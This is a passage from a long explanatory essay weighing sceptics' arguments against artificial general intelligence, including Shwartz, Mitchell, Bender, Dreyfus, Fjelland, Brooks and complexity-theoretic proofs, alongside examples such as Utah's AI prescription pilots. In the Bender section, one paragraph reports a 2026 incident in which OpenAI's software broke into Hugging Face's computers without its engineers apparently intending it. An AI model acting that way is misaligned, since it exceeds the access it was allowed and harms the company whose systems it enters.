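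A system can also lose accuracy because the world changes. The spread of face masks in 2020 was one such change. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 face recognition algorithms, all developed before the pandemic, on whether two photos showed the same person. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match a person to their own photo about 0.3% of the time. When the testers digitally added a mask to one of the photos, that rose to about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. People also find masked faces harder to recognize. Developers soon submitted new versions, some of which were much more accurate on masked faces.

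Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested changed conditions more deliberately in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a weather network's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms. The network could not forecast these storms accurately, but its forecasts of ordinary global weather were about as good as before, so an average score would have hidden the problem. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network had some success with Category 5 storms there. This suggests that it could generalize from one ocean to another, but not from weaker storms to much stronger ones.

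### Narrow by construction or by permission

The systems described so far are all narrow because of how they were built. AlphaFold cannot forecast rain because its inputs, outputs and training have nothing to do with rain. Other AI products do one job only because a company or regulator restricts them to it. For example, a customer-service chatbot may run on a general language model but have instructions to discuss only refunds. Both kinds look like single-purpose AI from the outside, so anyone who treats the number of such products as evidence against AGI needs to distinguish between them.

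In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah that uses AI to write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI may prescribe only for mild to moderate acne, and it may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

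Supervision loosens in three stages, according to a company post covered by ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with any case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

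These limits are legal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and bars the company from using this legal relief for any service outside its approved proposal. The contract also states that the relief is not an endorsement.

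Nolla's pilot is certainly narrow by permission, but it would be a mistake to cite it as an example of narrow construction, because it is unclear from the public descriptions what kind of model the software runs on. Patients scan their faces from five angles and fill in a questionnaire. According to the Bloomberg account that Sunil relays, the app then analyses the acne and excess oil and produces an "acne severity score". That step could easily be done by a single-task image network like the face recogniser, with grades of severity in place of names. Something must also combine the score with the patient's medical history and choose a treatment, and that could be a set of fixed rules, another small network or a large language model. Nolla Health calls its technology "proprietary AI", which would fit any of them.

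Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, is easier to classify. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, the kind that composes text or other content. In the attached proposal, Doctronic writes that its health assistant has handled more than 14 million chats, and cites a study in which the assistant's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care cases. In the pilot, however, the assistant may only renew prescriptions that a human has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not start or change a treatment. Each drug must also be on a fixed list, which has 190 entries according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

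A pharmacy assistant is likewise not allowed to diagnose patients, but that doesn't mean the assistant has only one skill. Still, a restriction can reflect doubt about whether a system is reliable. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, compared Utah's earlier pilot to giving a medical licence to "something that is not human". He and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. We can therefore tell little from Doctronic's limits about how broad its AI is, and its ability to converse about many things doesn't show that it could safely do the rest of a doctor's job.

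## Why did sceptics think such machines were unlikely to appear?

Around 2020, when most AI systems still did only one task, many experts thought a machine like C-3PO or Data was a very long way off, if anyone could build one at all. Members of a 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI, convened by the main American association of AI researchers, doubted that computers would begin designing ever more intelligent computers, according to Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). A later expert report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, went further and said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was surprised that AI researchers themselves would say this, in a passage quoted by *Book Review* (2020) on the blog Slate Star Codex.

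Superhuman robots are more than most of the stories require. Other sceptics doubted that a machine could have even ordinary, human-level general intelligence.

### Steve Shwartz's argument

The clearest statement of the case is HackerNoon's *Why You Shouldn't Fear Artificial General Intelligence*, the essay that made the point about face recognisers, dogs and elephants. HackerNoon's summary credits an Andrew Hammond, but Steve Shwartz almost certainly wrote it. The essay first appeared on AI Perspectives, a website Shwartz ran, according to the Judgment Call Podcast. Whole paragraphs also appear in Reedsy's *The Social Impact of AI*, the opening chapter of his book *Evil Robots, Killer Computers, and Other Myths*.

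Shwartz received a doctorate in cognitive science in 1979, joined Yale as an AI researcher and then helped start one of the first AI companies, according to New Equipment Digest's *Steve Shwartz*, which dates the book to February 2021. HackerNoon's copy of the essay is undated, but it discusses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020, so Shwartz probably wrote it within a few months of the book.

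His argument has five steps:

1. Fictional robots have AGI. They can do many dissimilar tasks, and they reason from common sense.
2. Every existing AI system does one narrowly defined task and has little or no common sense.
3. Researchers cannot extend the methods behind those systems to produce AGI.
4. Each proposed new route to AGI is only a vague idea.
5. AGI therefore belongs with time travel, which most people expect to remain fictional for centuries, if not forever.

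### Do AI systems still do only one task?

Shwartz's examples were Google Translate, Siri, face recognition and programs that play Go or poker, and his description fits most of them. As a claim about every AI system, it is false in December 2026. One language model can translate a letter, find the fault in a computer program and explain a tax rule. The change was already plain in March 2023, two years after his book, when Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. (Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but anyone with an account could soon check the breadth for themselves.)

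The linguist Emily Bender still defends a version of the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that protein-folding programs, Go players, translation software, face matching and language models are separate, purpose-built systems. She thinks companies group them under one name so that people will imagine a single machine that learns flexibly. This is a fair complaint about the word "AI", and AlphaFold is a separate program. But she treats translation and text generation as different products, while a modern language model does both.

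Hanna and Bender argue instead that a chatbot is proficient only at predicting words from other words. That accurately describes the main stage of training, but it is a poor guide to what the finished system can do, because people put nearly every kind of intellectual problem into words. A novelist and a tax lawyer both produce text, for example, but they need different skills to do it.

In *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here’s why* (2023), Carpenter argues that nobody can be good at language without being intelligent, since language is about the world. He adds that people also produce speech one word at a time, with only a little planning ahead.

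### Could a larger language model learn about the world?

Shwartz's most testable claim concerned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. He granted that it wrote better text, but he thought it had only extracted statistical patterns from its training data and had learned no facts about the world and no ability to reason. He saw "absolutely no evidence" that either would emerge from this approach.

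Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, held a similar view. He said in a conversation published by Stanford HAI that calculating the probability of the next word is different from reading, and that GPT-3 could not understand a sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does.

The prediction failed. Current models answer questions across most academic subjects and work through long problems step by step. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, according to Boyle's *Get a reality check on ‘Blade Runner’ and other AI visions* (2026). One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

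In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asks whether large language models reason abstractly or rely on something less robust, such as memorised training data. Memorisation cannot explain a proof that nobody had written before, though it may well explain some of the models' everyday answers.

Shwartz could reply that he doubted only whether size alone would be enough, and developers not only enlarged GPT-3 but also trained later models by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to make successful answers more likely. However, he had called reinforcement learning a dead end too.

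### The supposed dead ends

Shwartz thought that supervised learning, the method behind face recognisers, could never lead to AGI. Language models use nearly the same mathematics. They choose among tens of thousands of words and word fragments instead of the 500 employees' names in the earlier example, but the scores, shares and penalty work the same way. The main difference is that nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whichever word comes next. Developers can therefore train the models on a large part of everything people have written.

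Shwartz cited two eminent researchers in support. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 2017 that the field might have to throw out its dominant methods and start again. Yann LeCun had said that supervised and reinforcement learning would never produce common sense. But Shwartz also reports that LeCun's remedy was to scale up learning from unlabelled data, which is roughly what the makers of language models did.

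Shwartz then rejected four other routes to AGI. One was to scale up networks like GPT-3. Another was to build systems that learn as people supposedly do, by combining simple concepts and skills into more complex ones. He objected that psychologists had made very slow progress in understanding how people represent knowledge. Forty years earlier, they had argued about what happens in people's minds when they are asked the shape of a German shepherd's ears, and they still did not know. At that rate, he estimated, researchers would need "hundreds — maybe thousands — of years" to learn enough about human thought.

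The sceptics' argument is weakest where it assumes that engineers must understand how people think before they can build a machine that does the same work. Engineers did not need that understanding, since a chatbot can describe a dog's ears even though the debate about how people do so remains open.

His doubts about copying the brain were better founded. Researchers still understand too little about the brain to build a working mind by copying it, and none of today's leading models was built that way.

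The last route was faster computers. Shwartz pointed out that a computer with no programs can do nothing, however fast it is, and that a word processor on a computer fifty years from now will still only process words. Both statements are true, but a word processor is a misleading example because more computing power only makes it faster. With a learning program, developers can use more power to train a larger network on more data, and the larger network may be able to do things that the smaller one could not.

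The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind on this point. He wrote on his blog that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods would work so well on so many kinds of problems when researchers "merely" ran them on faster machines with more data. He thought honesty required people to change their views once they knew that the methods did work.

### What the sceptics could have known

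Judging Shwartz by what ChatGPT showed two years later would be unfair. GPT-3 often contradicted itself and failed at simple sums, and nobody had a theory that predicted how much better a larger model would be. Other informed people also misjudged the technology. Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, told Horgan in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* that ChatGPT had surprised him. It had overcome language-processing problems that he had predicted in his book nobody would solve soon.

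Sceptics also had good reason to discount new forecasts, because similar ones had been failing for sixty years. In 1960 Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

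A poor record of forecasts doesn't show that a technology is far away. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that important inventions have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that nobody should have been very sure either way. In 2021 the evidence suggested that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive soon, but Shwartz wrote that it "will not happen", which was much more than he could have known.

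### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Shwartz borrowed his best image from Etzioni, who compared optimism about AI to a child who climbs to the top of a tree, points at the Moon and says he is on his way there. Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited an earlier version, about a monkey, to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

Progress on one task need not be progress towards general intelligence, just as climbing a tree brings you slightly nearer the Moon but is no use for getting there. The comparison doesn't imply that general intelligence is out of reach, since people have reached the Moon by another method.

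Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, used the story to illustrate the first of four fallacies that she thought made people overconfident about AI: the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any impressive program is a "first step" towards AGI. Her examples were claims about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3. She was right about Deep Blue and Watson, which led to nothing general, but GPT-3 was a poor choice because its successors became much more general. Etzioni's image is hard to apply in advance, because it is difficult to tell which projects will fail to lead to AGI.

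The second fallacy Mitchell identified was the assumption that tasks easy for people are easy for machines, and that hard ones are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in 1988 that computers could play draughts like adults, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving through evolution, so people do both without noticing the effort, while deliberate reasoning is recent. Mitchell's examples of easy things that machines could not do were making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking along a crowded pavement. Machines have since become good at conversation, but her point has held up much better for physical tasks.

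Mitchell also warned against "wishful mnemonics", a term that the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that. Mitchell applied this to benchmarks. When a program beats people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists report that computers read better than people, though the program may have relied on statistical shortcuts in that test. This remains good advice, and it also applies to sceptics who describe a system as "merely predicting words", because that label doesn't settle what the system can do.

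The last fallacy on Mitchell's list was that intelligence is all in the brain. She cited research suggesting that human thought depends on the body, emotion and social life, and she doubted that anyone could separate a "pure" intelligence from these. She may be right about people, but language models now do a great deal of intellectual work without bodies, which counts against the idea that every general intelligence needs one. The models did learn from text written by people with bodies, though, so they may have gained some of the benefit indirectly.

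Mitchell argued that AGI was harder to build than people thought, but she did not say, as Shwartz did, that it would never come. She said that common sense was the main obstacle and that nobody yet knew how to give it to a machine. Most of her paper is about how to judge progress, so it has aged better than his essay.

### Learning from little data, and using a body

Two of the sceptics' doubts still have force. One is that people can often learn something new from very few examples, while AI systems typically need far more. Psychologists study this with the number game, in which someone sees one or more numbers and judges which others fit the same hidden rule. A person who sees only 16 might suppose that the rule is even numbers, square numbers or numbers close to 16. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people readily generalised in this way from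 one number, whereas a GPT model rarely went beyond the number it was given and needed several examples to generalise.

*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) offers similar evidence. People learned what they needed from a handful of videos, and often from a single good one. However, the comparison was small and informal, and the AI system also improved as it watched more videos.

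There is evidence on the other side. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model further training by reinforcement learning on one carefully designed problem. Its reasoning improved across several subjects, and more than it did with larger sets of problems. But the model had already trained on an enormous amount of text, so the single problem probably helped it use abilities it already had. An adult who learns from one video also starts with decades of experience. The fairest comparison would count all earlier learning, and a person reads or hears only a tiny fraction of the words in a large model's training data.

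The other surviving doubt is about physical skill, which matters more for robots like Andrew and Data. Machines now work well with text, but they still can't handle unfamiliar objects as well as people can. Shwartz said little about bodies and argued that C-3PO's mind was the impossible part. Today, C-3PO's talent for languages is much easier to reproduce than a person's ability to clear a table.

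### Is AGI like time travel?

Shwartz ended by listing other things that people expect to remain fictional: warp speed, human hibernation, invisibility, teleportation, uploading a mind into a computer and reversing ageing. He told readers to put AGI in the same category.

The ideas on this list all appear in science fiction, but that is no guide to which of them engineers could achieve. Under relativity, no spacecraft can accelerate past the speed of light, and the known schemes for a warp drive or for travel into the past need exotic conditions that may not exist anywhere. Hibernation breaks no physical law, and bears do it every winter. If people never hibernate on long space voyages, the reason will be biology, cost or lack of interest.

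AGI is more like hibernation than time travel, because general intelligence already exists in people. No known law of physics restricts it to brains. Even Maciej Cegłowski, who scorns fears about superintelligence, accepts that the mind arises from ordinary physics. In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, he says most people will find this premise easy to accept, though the physicist Roger Penrose would dispute it. If the premise is right, building a general intelligence might still be extremely difficult, but it would not face the same kind of obstacle as travelling into the past.

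The writer Venkatesh Rao offers a better version of the comparison in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. He says that expecting today's AI to become AGI is like expecting better and better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine. Like Etzioni's tree, his comparison is about the direction of progress, which is a question evidence can answer. Aeroplanes have become faster and safer since 1903 but have come no closer to time travel, whereas language models have become more general as developers improved them.

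### Emily Bender's position in 2026

Some sceptics have not changed their minds. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) calls AGI a marketing term and names Bender, Timnit Gebru, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij among the researchers who face online abuse for challenging the industry's claims. In November 2026, Boyle interviewed Bender about the television series *Blade Runner 2099*, in which strong and highly intelligent androids called replicants have overthrown the humans who made them. Bender said there was "absolutely no reason to believe" that this future "is even a possibility, let alone an inevitability".

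Bender thinks that "AI" names a collection of unrelated technologies, and that its promoters take advantage of the public's familiarity with science fiction. She also cites the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, in which John McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In her view, researchers have relied ever since on the unfounded assumption that a computer can compute intelligence.

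In the interview she also objected to the phrase "rogue agents". Boyle had raised an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's software broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bender said that such stories conceal what are "fundamentally companies doing cyber crimes". She is right that a company should answer for what its software does, but this is true of both narrow and general software, so it is not evidence about what machines can become. The incident also gives some reason to doubt her scepticism. There is no sign that OpenAI's engineers intended the break-in, as Boyle notes, and a purpose-built tool does not usually break into another company's computers without anyone planning it.

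The best reply to Bender is that there are at least some reasons to think a machine with a mind as broad as a replicant's could exist, though nothing about the replicants is inevitable. Brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, and machines now do many kinds of intellectual work that sceptics once expected to remain beyond them. Replicants would also need bodies that pass for human, which nobody knows how to build, and a rebellion would require much more than intelligence, but showing that such a mind is possible requires much less. Neither McCarthy's conjecture nor its denial has been proved, and to rule such a machine out, Bender would have to identify something that brains do and no machine could.

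## Is there a reason of principle why a machine could not match human intelligence?

Several philosophers and scientists think they have found something that brains do and no computer could. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) reports that many experts doubt a digital computer could ever have general intelligence, and cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among them. An argument of this kind is more ambitious than Shwartz's because, if sound, it would hold however good AI systems became. Shwartz reasoned largely from what AI systems could not do around 2020, so better systems could show that he was wrong.

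### The argument from the body

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, then an important centre of AI research, hired Dreyfus as a consultant. A year later he gave it a critical report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". By the account of Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed publishing it, and it went on to become the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, the 1972 book that grew out of it, argued roughly as follows:

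1. To make sense of a situation, people rely on skills and expectations that they gain by living in a body. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words.
2. A computer works only with definite facts and explicit rules.
3. Therefore a computer cannot make sense of situations as people do.

Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not make them ride better.

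Dreyfus thought that perception works in a similar way. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, only something strange. The person then considers whether it is milk and recognizes the taste. They don't consider petrol, because they are having a meal and already expect certain things of it. In Dreyfus's view, a computer has no such background. It has to build up the whole from details it has identified separately, whereas for people the whole determines what the details are.

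Dreyfus applied this argument to machines that type what someone says to them. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, so he thought further progress on such machines was unlikely. Phones now transcribe speech routinely. Dreyfus was right that the task requires context, and a modern speech recogniser uses the rest of the sentence to decide between similar sounds. But he was wrong to think that only a creature with a body could use context in this way. The second premise failed because a neural network learns from examples, and nobody writes down the rules it follows.

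*Embedded or embodied?*, a critical review of a later edition of the book, accuses Dreyfus of concluding from the failure of every computer so far that no computer could succeed. This is a little unfair, because Dreyfus wrote in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that a catalogue of past failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. He thought optimists still had to show how a machine could either do without the human context or have it programmed in. Learning from examples turned out to be another option.

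### Are computers "in the world"?

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, accepts that neural networks can handle tacit knowledge. Expert Go players often explain a judgement only by saying that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to make such judgements. But Go is an artificial world with fixed rules. Fjelland revives Dreyfus's argument in a different form, claiming that AGI is impossible because computers "are not in the world", meaning that they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act on anything.

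One of Fjelland's reasons concerns cause and effect. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, so we cannot learn from a correlation alone which causes the other. To find out, we have to change one and watch the other. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, households supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall water company had 315 deaths per 10,000, compared with 37 for customers of the Lambeth company. The physician John Snow suspected the water and sealed a pump, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland concludes that a computer cannot handle causes because it cannot physically intervene as Snow did.

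This doesn't follow. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never run an experiment on it; they read it or were told. Even the researchers, as Fjelland explains, had to compare existing patients because a proper trial would have taken decades. Some computers also intervene in a small way. An AI agent that changes one line of a faulty program, reruns it and checks whether the fault has gone is doing what Snow did with the pump, although only inside a computer.

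Fjelland's other evidence was a conversation with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes for seeming human. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's hand. The program answered correctly and called the question dumb, but when he asked why it was dumb, it changed the subject. He wrote that any child could have explained why, and that Mitsuku failed because it was not in the world. But current language models can explain what is odd about the question without having bodies, so Mitsuku's failure was due to its design.

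Fjelland takes a better example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist listens carefully to a waiting room full of terrified patients, yet they all get worse. We then learn that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners. Fjelland is surely right that nobody could understand these people by studying their brain chemistry, because what matters is where they are. But readers understand the story from a few sentences of text, without having been in a concentration camp, so it is not a good example of knowledge that requires a body.

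### Building intelligence from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion as an engineer. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he criticised the standard method of the time, in which a central program reasoned about symbols such as "box" and "banana" while researchers put off linking the symbols to real objects. He proposed that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. A robot built this way needs no detailed internal map, because "the world is its own best model" and the robot can look again.

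His robots had layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensing directly to movement. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved it in the direction of the combined force. A second layer sent Allen in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third looked for distant places and steered Allen towards them. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near and then scurry away, though no part of the program contained a plan for this.

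Like Moravec, Brooks pointed out that moving and sensing took far longer to evolve than reasoning. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

He considered the obvious objection that symbols might have been the great invention, since evolution moved quickly once it had them, and that engineers could therefore start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about robots, but it does not show that a machine without a body to control needs the same foundation. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a startling amount of activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature without concepts can do.

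Brooks seems to have been right about which abilities are harder but wrong about the order in which engineers had to build them. He dismissed typed input and output as "no longer of interest", but the early large language models had no other kind. These models could skip the stages he thought essential because people with bodies had already written down much of what they had learned. Brooks still writes about the subject, and in a post quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he remarked that the term "embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun right now".

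### Does mastering language open up everything else?

To explain why training on text achieved so much, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase imitates a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. To predict the next word in a recipe, a legal judgment or a physics solution, a model has to learn some cookery, law or physics. On this view, a model that learns to predict words well enough also gains the other abilities.

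Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess, do mathematics or compose music, so language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language models have no clean division between linguistic and reasoning abilities. A model can also pass problems it handles poorly to other software.

Other pioneers of AGI are less impressed. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people from much less reading. Goertzel says OpenAI's Astra model is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Both complaints are serious, but neither implies that these systems fall short because they lack a body.

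Calling language mastery "AGI-complete" is probably too strong if AGI includes manual skill. Knowing the one-sentence rule for balancing a bicycle does not enable someone to ride one. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that mastering language would enable a machine to do the tasks that people do mainly in words and other symbols. Those tasks include most intellectual work, so this claim is enough to answer Fjelland if AGI means the ability to do such work.

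### AGI, or only AGI without a robot?

Even if the argument from the body were sound, it would not rule out most fictional robots. Fjelland says computers will not acquire human-like intelligence *as long as* they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, and a robot might do all three. Andrew spends generations with one family and learns its habits, and Data lives among a crew who correct his social mistakes. HAL would have more trouble meeting these requirements, and a chatbot would have more still. Fjelland's argument would therefore rule out AGI only in machines without a robot body.

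Dreyfus went further in 1972. He thought a computer programmed with rules would fail "even [if it were] one on wheels which can operate manipulators". This would rule out C-3PO if engineers had to write his mind as a list of rules, but it has little bearing on a robot that learns. Dreyfus later took a milder position. According to a published abstract of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, he did not think AI fundamentally impossible, but he thought human-like intelligence would require a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

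It is hard to say how much a machine would need a body like ours to match human intelligence. People who have been blind or paralysed from birth can have ordinary intelligence, so no single sense or limb seems indispensable. But no human has ever grown up without a body, so human cases cannot settle the question. Language models are the closest thing to a test, but they learned from text written by people who have bodies.

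### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, approach the question through mathematics. They are willing to assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a machine could have a human-like mind in principle. They argue that nobody could build one in practice by machine learning, because the task would take an astronomical amount of time and data. (They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are also possible in principle.)

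They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. The engineer has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data consist of pairs: a situation, and something that a person did in it. The researchers write each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so a larger *n* means a more complex situation. Of all the possible behaviours *B*, only some, called *B*ₛ, are human-like in situation *s*. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

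Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like, and the fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would. If 16 of 64 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program only has to beat guessing by the margin ε(*n*), which can be very small. This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer doesn't need to succeed every time, only with a probability that satisfies the same limit.

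Their theorem is that this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. With *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needed 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. (Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an assumption about computation that nearly all specialists believe and nobody has proved.)

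The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives samples, each a string *x* with a single digit *y*, 0 or 1. One of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program exists that predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which, and it is much harder than it sounds. The proof then runs as follows:

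1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give the method samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with *x* as the "situation" and *y* as the "behaviour".
3. Test the resulting program on new samples, repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This answer is very probably right, so the method gives a fast solution to a problem that has none. The method therefore cannot exist.

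Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn any data that a computer can efficiently generate. Those data could come from a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method might learn this structure and still fail on the cryptographic data.

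Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the mathematics stays the same. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

Someone might defend the argument by saying that people can carry out any calculation with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some behaviour that is impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that the training data could include the written steps, or computer code for the same calculation, and either would make learning easier. Leaving them out would be like asking a machine to predict coded messages without the key, which no machine could do, but nobody would take that failure as a limit on intelligence.

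His objection seems decisive against the proof, although he says he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour could still be intractable for some reason that nobody has found. Children give us a reason to doubt this, since they learn to behave like the people around them in less than twenty years. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task by giving them inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others. Engineers give learning systems biases too, and experiments will have to show whether they can find ones good enough for everything people do.

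If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would show that nobody could reliably produce Data from examples of what people do, but not that he could never exist. Behaving like a person is also different from performing as well as one. Data is much worse than most people at sounding human but much better at calculation. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but AGI only needs to be human-level. Developers can train a program on tasks such as coding by checking whether its answers work, without asking what a person would have written.

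### Are minds too complex for mathematics?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a philosopher, draw the most sweeping conclusion. "An AGI is impossible," Smith said when their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). They thought that engineers could not even build a machine to rival a crow. The argument has two main premises, which University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* sets out, and a third that they state elsewhere:

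1. Human intelligence is something that a complex system does, namely the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can have human intelligence.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say that the obstacle to machines matching human intelligence is a lack of usable models, which faster computers would not fix. They call themselves strict materialists and do not appeal to a soul.

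Their main reason is that minds and their surroundings are "non-ergodic". A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the gamble seems to gain 5% a round. But a player with one win and one loss has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money. Someone who starts with $100 and has 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 52 cents. The average over all possible players is about $13,000, but a few extremely lucky players pull it up, so it is almost useless for predicting how a typical player will do.

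Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. A network's good results in training are guaranteed to carry over to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, that is, if they occur with the same statistics. Human life keeps changing, so this condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. This is a real problem, and it is why the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals lost accuracy in Indiana.

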